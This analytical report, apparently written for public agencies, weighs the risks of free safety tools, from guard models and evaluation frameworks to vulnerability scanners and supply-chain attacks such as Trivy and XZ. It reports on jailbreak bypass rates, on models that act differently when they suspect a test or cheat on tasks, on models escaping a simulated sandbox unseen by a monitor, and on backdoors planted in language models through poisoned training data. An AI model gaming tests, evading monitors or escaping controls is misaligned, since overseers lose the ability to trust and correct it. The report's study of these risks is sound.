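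OpenAI itself uses several defences. It trains its main models to respond safely, and it runs small, fast classifiers that flag content in sensitive areas for Safety Reasoner to assess. In some recent launches, it used up to 16% of its total computing on safety reasoning. A city that downloads the free model gets a slightly weaker version of one of these defences. OpenAI never presented the free model as a complete defence, so much of the false assurance would have to come from adopters who didn't read the documentation.

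In *OpenAI's new safety tools*, Nolan (2025) reports that some security experts warned that publishing the internal settings of OpenAI's guard models would help attackers find inputs that get past them, leaving companies with a false sense of security. David Krueger, an AI safety professor, said the release could help attackers as well as defenders. OpenAI's own tests give the worry some support. In one, a user tried to trick the model into writing "access granted" against its instructions. The larger guard model resisted 73% of the time and the smaller 51%, both somewhat worse than the general models OpenAI had built them from. The guard models are meant for classification, but OpenAI ran this test in conversation, so the rates for classification could be quite different.

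Testers who adapt their attacks to a specific filter have defeated most published filters. The UK government announcement *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that every system the Institute tested could still be bypassed in some way, though the time its testers needed to find a general bypass rose from minutes to several hours between model generations.

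Robert Trager, the co-author of the race models, still defended the release. He told Nolan that his team had accidentally found a method that beat all the major developers' safeguards about 95% of the time. He argued that determined attackers will get through anyway, so it is useful to give developers something that stops the less determined. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute expected some short-term pain and stronger defences later. Both seem right about the value of the tool. A city can benefit from a filter that stops casual misuse, as long as it doesn't connect the chatbot to benefit records on the assumption that the filter will stop everyone.

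### When the model suspects a test

An agency that tests an AI model with a free evaluation framework such as Inspect can get false assurance from a good score. The usual reason is that the questions leave something out, but recent models may also recognise the test and behave differently in it. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes two forms this can take. A model may underperform when testers are looking for dangerous abilities, or it may appear more honest and cooperative than it would be in real use, particularly if its release seems to depend on the result.

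Models now very often consider whether they are being evaluated. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its findings on this in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* in December 2026. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that this behavior had risen from near zero in Chinese models to close to American levels within a few months. This matters to governments that prefer Chinese open models because they can run them on their own machines.

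A model can consider that it might be in a test and still behave as it otherwise would have, so the 96% figure doesn't by itself show that the scores are wrong. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an experiment in which Claude Fable 5.2, the generally available version of the same model, was given a task with a tempting shortcut. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment was a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice called it very tentative.

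The same post shows how a clean result can mislead. A closer reading showed that the few recorded cases of Fable 5.2 cheating on peralice's other tasks were real, though they were so rare that they had looked like mistakes by the automatic grader. The model's description of its solution gave numbers slightly different from those in its code, and the difference mattered, but someone skimming the transcripts would have missed it.

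*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic examines a model's internal states during automated audits and scores how far awareness of being tested shaped a real choice. Mythos 5.2 reached the threshold on this score in 43% of transcripts and Claude Opus 5.5 in 36%. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how the behaviour changed or by how much, so readers can't correct the audit results for it.

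By contrast, in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that AI agents handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, across all six models studied. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for did. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the purpose moved the results substantially in opposite directions. This suggests that the gap comes less from a model knowing it is being tested than from its guess about what the testers want.

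So a score can be too high or too low, and a small agency may have no way to tell. A company with millions of real conversations can compare them with its tests, as OpenAI did, but a county that runs a free framework once, before launch, has no such data. This may not matter much for factual questions, such as whether a resident qualifies for a housing grant, because the right answer is the same in a test and in use. It matters more when the agency wants to know whether an AI agent with access to its files will stay within its instructions.

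One remedy is to keep checking after launch. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) notes that even a perfect pre-release test covers only a single moment, and cites the evaluation organisation METR's view that such testing is no longer enough on its own. But monitors, like scanners, can miss things, so the absence of an alarm doesn't prove that nothing happened. In another AISI experiment, which 凤凰网 also describes, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their written reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's actual attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models.

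Those figures overstate the danger in normal use, because AISI tested a version of the model with its safeguards switched off and left out the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but a catch rate measured on an earlier model may not hold for a new one.

### Watching less closely with a machine's help

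So far we have assumed that staff keep finding 60 flaws in 100 unless a manager cuts their hours. But even with the same hours, they may find fewer because they rely too much on the tool's verdict, an over-reliance that psychologists call automation bias.

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, a 1999 paper by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, describes an experiment in which students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some had an automated aid that was usually right, and others had no aid. On the few occasions when the aid failed to announce a problem, students who had it noticed about 59% of the problems, while students without it noticed 97% of the same ones. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the other instruments showed that it was wrong.

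Professionals also rely too much on automated tools. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate breast scans alongside ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of scans correctly when the suggested rating was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group fell from 82% to about 45%, so expertise reduced the effect but did not remove it.

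Neither experiment involved officials using a free security scanner, and in both, the machine's errors had immediate consequences, which they often don't in real work. Still, the example of 100 flaws shows how much a similar effect could matter. In the flight simulation, having the aid reduced detection of the problems it missed by about two fifths. Suppose a scanner reduces staff's detection of the flaws it misses by the same proportion. If staff and scanner miss flaws independently, the agency now misses 38 instead of 24, close to the 40 it missed without the scanner. If the scanner mostly finds flaws that staff would have found anyway, the agency misses 45, more than it did without the scanner, even though it hasn't cut staff or review time.

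This calculation assumes that staff see the scanner's results first. If they review the software before reading the scanner's report, they can't rely on it, and the agency keeps the full gain. But they also spend time finding flaws that the scanner would have listed anyway, which is probably why many offices would read the report first.

### Keeping the old checks

Defenders of free tools reply that an imperfect tool still helps when added to existing checks. This has to be true if the existing checks stay as good as they were, because a scanner can't make staff miss a flaw they would have found anyway. At worst, the scanner finds nothing new and the agency loses only the time it took to run it.

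Some practical evidence also supports the reply. Mike Moore, an accessibility coordinator at the Texas Health and Human Services Commission, wrote in 2017 that his agency's developers had begun checking their pages with the free WAVE tool, which had brought a "dramatic drop" in the faults found at later quality checks. He gave no numbers, and the later checks couldn't count faults that both stages missed. But the agency had kept those checks, and catching simple faults early presumably left its reviewers more time for difficult ones. After its audit, GDS similarly recommended that teams use automated tools together with manual checks and tests with real users.

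An agency could copy GDS's method to learn whether it can safely cut any staff review. It would plant known flaws in a spare copy of its system, run the tool, and have staff search the same copy without seeing the tool's report. The trial needs a fairly large number of planted flaws. If a tool finds 8 of 20, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 64%, while finding 40 of 100 narrows the range to roughly 30% to 50%. The most useful result is the number of flaws the tool found that staff missed. If that number is close to zero, the agency should keep all the staff review it had before.

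## When the safety tool is the way in for an attacker

A scanner can harm its adopter even if it finds every flaw, because an attacker may have tampered with the installed copy. Good's theorem excludes this case by assuming that the tool creates no new access, but security tools usually do. In March 2026, hackers used a free scanner to get into the European Commission's cloud account.

### Why attackers target security tools

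If a thousand organisations use the same free program, a criminal can corrupt that program once and let the victims install it themselves, instead of breaking into each one separately. This is called a supply-chain attack. Any popular program can be used this way, but security tools are especially good targets because of where they run.

Suppose a county's web team changes the page where residents apply for building permits. An automated pipeline tests the new code, scans it for flaws and puts it on the website. The last step needs a key to the county's cloud account. The scanner only needs to read the code, but it often runs on the same machine as the step that uses the key, so malicious code in the scanner can read the key too.

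Security tools also attract less suspicion. Staff would normally worry about a program that searched thousands of files for passwords, but some scanners do this to warn about passwords that programmers have left in their code by mistake. Staff also tend to let scanners update themselves, because an old version may miss new flaws, so an attacker who corrupts an update can reach many adopters within hours.

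### The European Commission breach

Trivy is a free, open-source vulnerability scanner maintained by Aqua Security, which also sells a commercial platform containing it. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers exploited a mistake in the project's set-up on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in late February 2026 and took a privileged access token. The Trivy team disclosed the incident on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but it missed some, and the attackers kept a way in for another 18 days.

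At 17:43 UTC on 19 March, the attackers published a false new release of Trivy, numbered 0.69.4. They also moved 76 of the 77 release labels of a companion program, which runs Trivy inside GitHub pipelines, so that they pointed to malicious code. A user who had chosen a version years earlier and never changed it could therefore receive the malware that evening. To make the change look normal, the attackers copied the authors' names, dates and comments from the original releases.

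About half of the 204-line malicious script in the companion program stole credentials, and the rest ran the real scan, so users got the report they expected. The script encrypted whatever it found and sent it to a web address that differed from Aqua's by two swapped letters. The Trivy team noticed at 20:38 and started removing the malicious files, but according to Aqua's timings, the altered companion program remained available until 05:40 the next morning, almost twelve hours after the attack began.

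The Commission received a compromised version of the tool "through normal software update channels", according to CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU institutions. The same day, the attackers obtained a key to the Commission's account at Amazon Web Services, a cloud-computing provider. The account supports europa.eu, the platform for the EU's public websites, and the key carried management rights over other Commission accounts. The attackers then looked for more keys using TruffleHog, another security tool, which helps organisations find exposed credentials. They also attached a new key to an existing user, which was less conspicuous than creating a new user.

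Nobody at the Commission noticed for five days. On 24 March its security centre received alerts about possible misuse of the account and an unusual amount of network traffic. The Commission told CERT-EU the next day and disabled the keys, and it announced the breach on 27 March. On 28 March the extortion group ShinyHunters published the stolen data, about 91.7 gigabytes compressed and 340 uncompressed.

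The data came from websites hosted for up to 71 clients, of which 42 were parts of the Commission and at least 29 were other EU bodies. The European Medicines Agency, the border agency Frontex and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, may have lost data, according to The Next Web's *Hackers breached the European Commission by poisoning the security tool*. CERT-EU found names, usernames and email addresses, along with 51,992 files of outgoing email. Most were automatic notices with little in them, but some were "bounce-back" replies that may repeat what a member of the public had written.

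The attackers took no website offline, and CERT-EU found no sign that they had used the key to enter other accounts. CERT-EU expressed high confidence that Trivy was the way in, but its evidence was indirect: the timing matched, the malware was built to steal this kind of credential, and the Commission had been running a compromised version. Help Net Security's *Trivy supply chain attack enabled European Commission cloud breach* (2026) noted that nobody knew whether the people who took the key had given ShinyHunters their access or only let it publish the stolen data.

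The Commission notified the EU's data protection supervisor, as the law required, and from 31 March held meetings with the affected clients. (A different attack, which it detected in October, exposed the names and email addresses of people using its EU Academy site, as Kovacs (2026), in *European Commission Uncovers Data Breach in Cyberattack Investigation*, reported.)

CERT-EU advised other users of Trivy to install a safe version, replace every credential the tool might have seen and search their logs for signs of theft. Much of its longer-term advice was about limiting what a corrupted tool can reach. For example, it said pipelines should have cloud keys only if they need them, and each key should permit only what the job requires. CERT-EU also recommended checking the digital signatures on updates, keeping a list of the outside tools that each pipeline uses, and setting alerts for unusual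 behaviour, such as a scanner contacting an unfamiliar server.

An adopter who only removes the malware remains exposed, because the thief still has the keys. TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* (2026) reported that the researcher Kevin Beaumont tested some keys stolen in the same campaign and found them still working nearly five months later, although the organisation concerned insisted it had replaced them.

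### Other victims of the same campaign

Aqua found that the malware in Trivy contained text attributing it to TeamPCP, a criminal group that had been corrupting open-source tools since late 2025. *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026) quotes the journalist Andy Greenberg's description of the group's method. The group plants malware in a tool that programmers use, steals the credentials of programmers who install it, and uses those credentials to corrupt the tools those programmers publish.

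The build system of LiteLLM, a program that connects users to more than 100 AI models, automatically installed the compromised version of Trivy. The attackers then used a stolen credential to publish two malicious versions of LiteLLM, which were available for only 40 minutes. The security firm CloudSEK still put the number of exposed organisations at more than 2,500, according to SecurityWeek's *Over 2,500 Organizations Impacted by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack*. CloudSEK cautioned that exposure doesn't prove a break-in, and another firm, SOCRadar, concluded that most of the organisations had been hit earlier, probably through Trivy itself.

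Government agencies could lose data even if they refused to run the scanner, because their suppliers might use it. *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (Hartman, 2026) relays a report that attackers used credentials stolen through Trivy to copy more than 300 private code collections from the networking company Cisco, including some that belonged to US government agencies.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added the Trivy flaw to its list of flaws that attackers are known to be using. CISA gave federal agencies about two weeks to follow Aqua's instructions or stop using the product, according to the entry reproduced in stack.watch's *Aquasecurity Trivy v0.69.4 Supply Chain Compromise via Credentials*. Hartman wrote that CISA had published no separate advisory on the campaign by 8 April, and that Singapore's cybersecurity agency was the only one in the world that had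 published one.

In August 2026 Australian police charged two men, aged 21 and 23, over their alleged part in TeamPCP. Investigators estimated that the campaign had compromised more than 1,000 organisations, exposed more than 500,000 credentials and led to repairs costing hundreds of millions of dollars worldwide (Martin, 2026, *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree*).

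### When the added risk outweighs the benefit

None of this proves that the Commission should have refused Trivy. The scanner had presumably helped it fix flaws that other attackers would have used, though nobody can observe any breaches it prevented. Before adopting a scanner, an adopter has to compare the risk of an attack through the tool with the risk of leaving flaws unfixed without it.

Let p₀ be the yearly chance of an ordinary breach without the tool, p₁ the chance with it, and D the damage such a breach does. Let q be the extra yearly chance that someone gets in through the tool, and K the damage in that case. The tool does net harm if

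q × K > (p₀ − p₁) × D

Suppose an agency faces a 5% yearly risk of a $1 million breach, and a free scanner cuts this to 4%, which saves $10,000 a year on average. If the scanner also brings a 0.3% yearly risk of a $5 million breach, that costs $15,000 a year on average, so the agency is $5,000 a year worse off. The agency would probably not notice the loss, because such a breach would happen about once in 333 years, and in nearly every year the scanner would seem to be a clear success.

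The result is sensitive to the numbers. The scanner breaks even if the added risk is 0.2% a year instead of 0.3%, or if the damage is $3.3 million instead of $5 million. The table shows other cases.

| Case | Yearly gain from fewer ordinary breaches | Yearly cost of the added risk | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $10,000 | $15,000 | −$5,000 |
| Added risk of 0.1% | $10,000 | $5,000 | +$5,000 |
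| Limited credentials, so a break-in through the tool costs $1 million | $10,000 | $3,000 | +$7,000 |
| A second scanner that mostly repeats the first, cutting the risk from 4% to 3.7% | $3,000 | $15,000 | −$12,000 |

The last row is a reason not to keep adding free scanners. Each new one tends to find fewer problems that the others missed, as the government's test of accessibility checkers showed, but it brings its own full risk of compromise.

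Realistic numbers are hard to estimate. If the repairs in the TeamPCP campaign cost $500 million across 1,000 organisations, the average was $500,000, a tenth of the figure in the example. At that value of K, the scanner has a net benefit of $8,500 a year. However, repair costs leave out the harm to people whose details leaked, and an agency is likely to underestimate K if other people bear most of it. In the Commission's case, at least 29 of the 71 affected clients were separate bodies that probably had no say in which scanner the Commission ran.

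The added risk, q, depends partly on how often the tool runs. The altered companion program was available for about twelve hours, so a pipeline that ran the scanner once a week at a random time had about a 7% chance of running the altered program, and one that ran the scanner once a day had a 50% chance. If one scanner in fifty were attacked like this each year, and every affected adopter lost the full $5 million, weekly scanning would add a risk of 0.14% a year, which is below the break-even point. Daily scanning would add 1%, five times the break-even point. The one in fifty is a guess, and Trivy isn't a fair sample because it is famous for having been attacked. But the calculation suggests that the same free scanner can be worth adopting for one agency and not for another because they run it at different frequencies.

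### Backdoors planted on purpose

TeamPCP broke into a project that other people ran. Someone with legitimate control of a tool could also plant a backdoor, a hidden way in. The adopter then can't rely on the maintainers for a warning.

The best-documented case is XZ Utils, a free file-compression program included in many Linux systems. It isn't a safety tool, but safety tools run on systems that contain it, and hardly any adopter would have chosen it deliberately. One unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained it. In late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began contributing. Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024) describes how, in 2022, people new to the project's mailing list began complaining that Collin was too slow with updates. Tan eventually became co-maintainer and could add code without anyone else's approval (The Intercept, 2024).

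Two releases of xz in early 2024 contained a backdoor that affected SSH, the program administrators use to log in to machines remotely. Andres Freund, a software engineer, noticed that SSH logins on his test system were using a surprising amount of processor time. He published his findings on 29 March 2024 in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*. By then the backdoor had reached beta versions of some Linux systems but not most machines in everyday use.

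CISA officials concluded that security shouldn't depend on a single volunteer, and that companies using open-source software should give money or developers' time in return, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The same argument applies to governments, because a ministry that takes a free tool and contributes nothing may be relying on someone as overworked as Collin was.

American concern about who maintains free software also covers the maintainer's country. In 2025 the security firm Hunted Labs pointed out that more than 30 Pentagon projects used fast-glob, a file-finding package whose only maintainer worked for the Russian technology company Yandex. The firm reported no malicious code in it, and the maintainer said nobody had ever asked him to tamper with it. It is reasonable to worry that a government could put pressure on a maintainer who lives within its reach, but nationality is a weak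 guide to risk. Jia Tan's name and apparent location could have been invented, and the two men charged in the TeamPCP case lived in Perth.

The most serious allegation against a donor concerns the African Union's $200 million headquarters in Addis Ababa, which opened in 2012. China paid for the building and its computer systems, most of which the Chinese company Huawei supplied, according to New America's *What’s the Deal with Huawei and This African Union Headquarters Hack?* (2019). In January 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde, citing unnamed African Union sources, reported that the network had copied confidential data to servers in Shanghai every night for five years. Technicians had discovered this a year earlier, when they noticed that data use peaked between midnight and 2 am, while the building was empty, according to Quartz's *China “gifted” the African Union a headquarters building*.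 Le Monde reported that the African Union then replaced its servers, and that a search found microphones in desks and walls.

China denied the allegation, and its ambassador to the African Union, Kuang Weilin, called the story "preposterous and absurd" (Hong Kong Free Press, 2018). The allegation rests on anonymous sources, and even if the nightly copying happened as described, traffic to Shanghai doesn't establish who arranged it. But the case illustrates a difficulty with large gifts. An adopter can uninstall a scanner in an afternoon, but if the whole network was a gift, the adopter has nothing independent left to check it with.

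### Backdoors in AI models

Governments can have someone read the code of an open-source scanner, but reading code doesn't help with a guard model, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training. Nobody can tell from those numbers what the model will do with every message.

Souly, Rando and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested how much bad training data it takes to plant a backdoor in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary writing, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish.

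Models of every size learned from 250 documents to produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise, but 100 documents weren't enough. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the text, which would make large models very hard to poison because they train on so much of it. The result suggests that a model's size gives little protection, since an attacker only needs to get a few hundred pages onto the public web and into the training data.

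Gibberish is a fairly harmless outcome, which the team chose because it is easy to measure during training, and 13 billion parameters is small by the standards of 2026. In a further experiment, though, the team adjusted an existing model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using examples in which it complied with harmful requests if a trigger phrase followed them. The model learned to comply when the trigger was present and still refused the same requests without it. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the total.

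A guard model with this kind of backdoor could block harmful messages correctly in every test a city ran, then allow any message that contained a certain phrase. Souly and colleagues point out that ordinary evaluations can miss backdoors because testers would have to find the trigger by chance. Nobody has shown that any free guard model from a major donor contains a backdoor. But a dishonest donor could plant one much more easily than an outsider could, because the donor controls all the training data.

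In these experiments, more training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoors, at a speed that depended on how the team had planted them. But few public bodies could retrain a model. A city is better off keeping tenants' records where the chatbot can't access them, which it already needs to do to guard against the safety tool's ordinary misses.

### Whether paying or open code protects the adopter

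Defenders of free tools reply that paid software fails in the same way. In 2020, attackers whom the US government identified as Russian intelligence hid malicious code in updates to Orion, a network-monitoring product that SolarWinds sold to governments and large companies. About 18,000 customers installed the updates, and the attackers then broke into nine federal agencies. The malicious code went unnoticed for around nine months, compared with three hours in the Trivy attack. Microsoft later offered the government free security upgrades in response to the SolarWinds breach.

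This is a good reply to anyone who thinks charging for software makes it safe. But it doesn't settle whether an agency is better off with the tool than without it, because an agency that turns down a free scanner may well go without one. A paid scanner with the same q and K would also do net harm, and would cost money.

The malicious Trivy release never reached Aqua's paying customers. Aqua reported no sign that its commercial product was affected, and said that its paid edition deliberately lags behind the free one while staff review each change. Free users are therefore the first to run each release. This doesn't mean that Aqua neglected them, since trying out new code in the open before adding it to a commercial product is common and often useful to both groups. The CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee (2024) raised the related concern that if a company keeps security improvements for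 the paid version of a product, customers have an incentive to save money by running the less secure free version.

The other common reply is that open code lets outsiders catch backdoors, as Freund did with XZ. If the code had been secret, he could have noticed slow logins but would have had a much harder time tracing the cause. Openness also helped after the Trivy attack, when security firms outside Aqua analysed the malware and found more corrupted releases.

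But reviewing public code didn't catch the XZ backdoor before its release. Part of it was only in the packaged files that people download, not in the public development copy, TechTarget reported. Someone who read every line of that copy would have missed the step that activated the backdoor. Freund found it from its side effects, and staff noticed the Commission's breach and the alleged African Union spying through unusual network traffic. A small agency is therefore likely to get more protection from watching what its tools do, especially which servers they contact, than from the code being public.

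Catching a bad release quickly doesn't undo the theft. The Trivy team caught its bad release in under three hours, but the malware needed to run only once to steal a key.

### Freezing a version or taking every update

An adopter can avoid malicious updates by staying on an older, clean release. On GitHub, a pipeline can request a release by its label or by its fingerprint, a long code calculated from the release's contents. Whoever controls the project can move a label to different files, as the attackers did, but changing the files changes the fingerprint. Pipelines that used the fingerprint of an older, clean release of the companion program kept running the same code. Aqua called this the only reliable protection, and warned that GitHub had displayed an "Immutable" badge beside the malicious releases.

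Freezing a version also creates a risk, because attackers eventually learn about flaws in any program. In 2017 criminals stole the personal data of about 147 million people from the credit agency Equifax through a flaw in Apache Struts, a free open-source package. A fix had been available for two months before they got in. An agency that freezes a version and never updates it runs the same risk. CERT-EU therefore recommended both fingerprints and regular updates. An agency can do both if someone checks each new release before changing the fingerprint, but that takes staff time.

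A less demanding compromise is to wait a set number of days before installing anything new, in the hope that somebody else finds any problem first. A one-week delay would have protected an adopter from the malicious Trivy release and both bad versions of LiteLLM, but not from the XZ backdoor, which went unnoticed for about five weeks.

Suppose that, in the $10,000 against $15,000 example, two thirds of malicious releases are discovered within a week. Waiting a week before installing each release then cuts the cost of the added risk from $15,000 to $5,000 a year. If the delay also loses a tenth of the scanner's benefit, the agency still gains $9,000, so the scanner is worth $4,000 a year instead of costing $5,000. Waiting works only if other adopters install releases sooner. If everyone waited a week, fewer users would be in a position to notice a bad release, and more bad releases would go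 undetected that long. The agency should also make an exception when attackers are already using a flaw that the new release fixes, because each day of delay leaves it exposed to a known attack.

Freezing a program at one version is somewhat easier with scanners than with most software. Trivy, for instance, downloads its list of known flaws separately from the program, so an agency can freeze the program and still check for flaws published yesterday. The agency also has to freeze the program's dependencies. If it fixed its version of the UK's Inspect framework but let the installer choose the newest numpy each time, it would still be running code that nobody there had looked at.

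## The work of running the tool, and what happens when it is withdrawn

Running a free tool involves other jobs besides checking each new release before installing it. Donors sometimes help with these, but the adopter's own staff do most of them.

### Jobs that come with the gift

Before anyone installs the tool, staff need to find out what it can read, where it sends data and which credentials it needs. This might take a few days for a scanner on a parking website, but it takes far longer for sensitive systems. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued in Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, the Pentagon vetted the company for 18 months before clearing it to support classified projects. AI models may also need a full review more often than ordinary software, because the supplier can't patch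 a finished Claude model and has to train a replacement. The Pentagon and the cloud providers that host the model test each new version the Pentagon wants to use.

Setting a tool up can take expert help. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the general commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic had to work with outside partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's work. Small Wars Journal (2026), summarising a Financial Times report, wrote that about six Anthropic engineers were working on site at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, to put Mythos into use. If the NSA needs that much help, a county IT office would probably get little out of the same model without help.

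A tool that runs on the adopter's own machines also needs computing power. OpenAI's larger free guard model needs a graphics processor with about 80 gigabytes of memory. Renting one for $2.50 an hour all year would cost a city about $21,900. Testing updates also takes time. If Inspect kept up its September pace, an agency that spent an hour testing each release would use 120 hours a year, almost enough to cancel out the monitor's benefit in the payment-system example. The agency could skip most releases, and probably should unless they fix something it needs.

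Staff then have to learn to read the results, and so do their successors. But fixing the flaws a tool finds usually takes the most work. In December 2021 researchers disclosed a severe flaw in Log4j, a free package that many programs use to keep records of what they do. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, reported in 2022 that one federal cabinet department had spent 33,000 hours responding, the equivalent of about 16 people working full-time for a year. Log4j isn't a safety tool, and a paid package could have had the same flaw, but the figure gives an idea of how much work a single entry on a scanner's list can create.

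Public bodies also seem to fix flaws more slowly than companies do. Veracode, which sells code testing, reported in 2025 that public-sector organisations took an average of 315 days to fix half of their flaws, compared with 252 days across all the organisations it studied.

### Four hundred reports and one half-time engineer

In a hypothetical small agency, a free scanner reports 400 flaws in six months, of which 120 are real. Checking a report takes an hour, and fixing a real flaw takes ten. One engineer works on this half-time, for a total of 520 hours. Checking every report first takes 400 hours, which leaves enough time for 12 repairs. The agency ends the six months with 108 known flaws still unfixed. Checking every report and fixing every real flaw would take 1,600 hours, about three times the time available.

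The engineer can repair more flaws by fixing each real one as soon as it turns up. In 520 hours, the engineer can check 130 reports, find 39 real flaws and fix them all. That is more than three times as many repairs, because the engineer spends no time checking reports that nobody will act on. But it may leave the agency in more danger. Suppose 20 of the 120 real flaws would let an attacker take over the system. An engineer who has checked everything can use all 12 repairs on those 20, whereas one who takes reports as they arrive will fix only six or seven of them.

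Ranking reports by severity brings both benefits if the ranking is accurate. If all 20 severe flaws are among the scanner's top 50 reports, and the other 30 are false alarms, checking those reports and fixing the flaws takes 250 hours. The remaining 270 hours allow another 70 checks and 20 repairs, so the engineer fixes 40 flaws, including every severe one. If the top 50 contain only ten of the severe flaws, the engineer fixes about 38 flaws, of which 12 or 13 are severe, roughly as many severe flaws as the engineer would fix by checking everything. Rankings do go wrong, often because a general severity score doesn't reflect whether the affected server is connected to the internet.

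Some newer tools also draft the repair. If a draft cuts the engineer's time per flaw from ten hours to four, spent reading, testing and installing the change, the results improve again.

| How the engineer works | Reports checked | Flaws fixed | Severe flaws fixed (of 20) | Real flaws left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything, then fix the worst | 400 | 12 | 12 | 108 |
| Fix real flaws as they turn up | 130 | 39 | 6 or 7 | 81 |
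| Start with the scanner's top 50 | 120 | 40 | 20 | 80 |
| Check everything, with drafted fixes | 400 | 30 | 20 | 90 |
| Start with the top 50, with drafted fixes | 232 | 72 | 20 | 48 |

The gain shrinks if the drafts are often wrong. If one in five fails after four hours' work and the engineer then has to do the repair by hand, the average repair takes six hours, so an engineer who checks everything first would fix 20 flaws instead of 30.

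Once repairs are quick, checking takes most of the time. If a model also cut each check to 15 minutes, the engineer could check all 400 reports in 100 hours and fix 105 of the 120 flaws. But an engineer who checks that quickly may just be accepting the model's verdict, a risk known as automation bias.

Even in the worst row of the table, the agency ends up with 12 fewer flaws than before. Whether it is better off depends on what the engineer would otherwise have done with the 520 hours. If the engineer would have spent them installing suppliers' security updates at two hours each, the agency has given up 260 updates for 12 repairs. Criminals often break in through flaws that already have a published fix, as they did at Equifax, so the updates would probably have protected the agency better. A manager can avoid this by capping the hours spent on the scanner, but that is harder once there is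 a written list of 108 open flaws, which may create legal duties and would be very useful to an attacker.

### Reports arriving faster than repairs

Maintainers of free software had a similar problem in 2026. Willy Tarreau helps handle security reports for Linux, the free operating system that runs most web servers. He wrote that spring that the team was receiving between five and ten reports a day, up from two or three a week about two years earlier. Most of the new reports were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers.

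Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a free program for transferring data, ended its cash rewards for security reports at the end of January 2026. Fewer than one in twenty of the reports sent in 2025 were real, and many were AI-generated. By April the worthless reports had mostly stopped, but Stenberg complained that so many good ones were arriving that they took hours of every day. Better AI models therefore removed much of the wasted checking but didn't reduce the total work, because correct reports need repairs.

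When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said that more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. That figure overstates the lasting backlog, because Anthropic was still checking many of the findings and passing them on. But as in the example of the half-time engineer, the search finishes long before the repairs.

The supply of severity scores, which help engineers choose what to fix, is also under strain. The US standards agency NIST runs a free public database that adds details such as these scores to published flaws, and many scanners draw on it. In April 2026 NIST said it would concentrate on a priority group of flaws instead of analysing them all, after submissions more than tripled between 2020 and 2025.

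Many of the people who do the repairs are unpaid. In a 2024 survey by Tidelift, a company that paid maintainers on behalf of its customers, 60% of the maintainers who responded described themselves as unpaid hobbyists, and about the same share had quit a project or considered quitting. The true shares could be lower, because Tidelift had a commercial interest in showing that maintainers need money and discontented maintainers may have been more likely to respond. Even so, a scanner that finds a flaw in someone else's package may well be adding to a volunteer's work, and the agency can do little until the volunteer responds. An agency with a capable engineer would do more good by sending a tested fix than by forwarding the scanner's report.

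### When a free service ends

MS-ISAC, which warns American public bodies about cyberattacks, charged them nothing for about two decades, and the federal government provided much of its funding. In March 2025 CISA cut its support by about $10 million a year. The Center for Internet Security, the nonprofit that runs MS-ISAC, then spent more than $1 million a month of its own money to keep services going until its agreement with CISA ended on 30 September. On 1 October it began charging membership fees that rise with the size of the member's budget.

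CISA argued that the cuts removed duplication, and said it would support states and localities directly through grants, free tools and its own advisers. A well-staffed state could probably manage with that support, but small towns had the most to lose. Many American local governments start their financial year on 1 July, so they had already adopted their budgets when the fee began in October.

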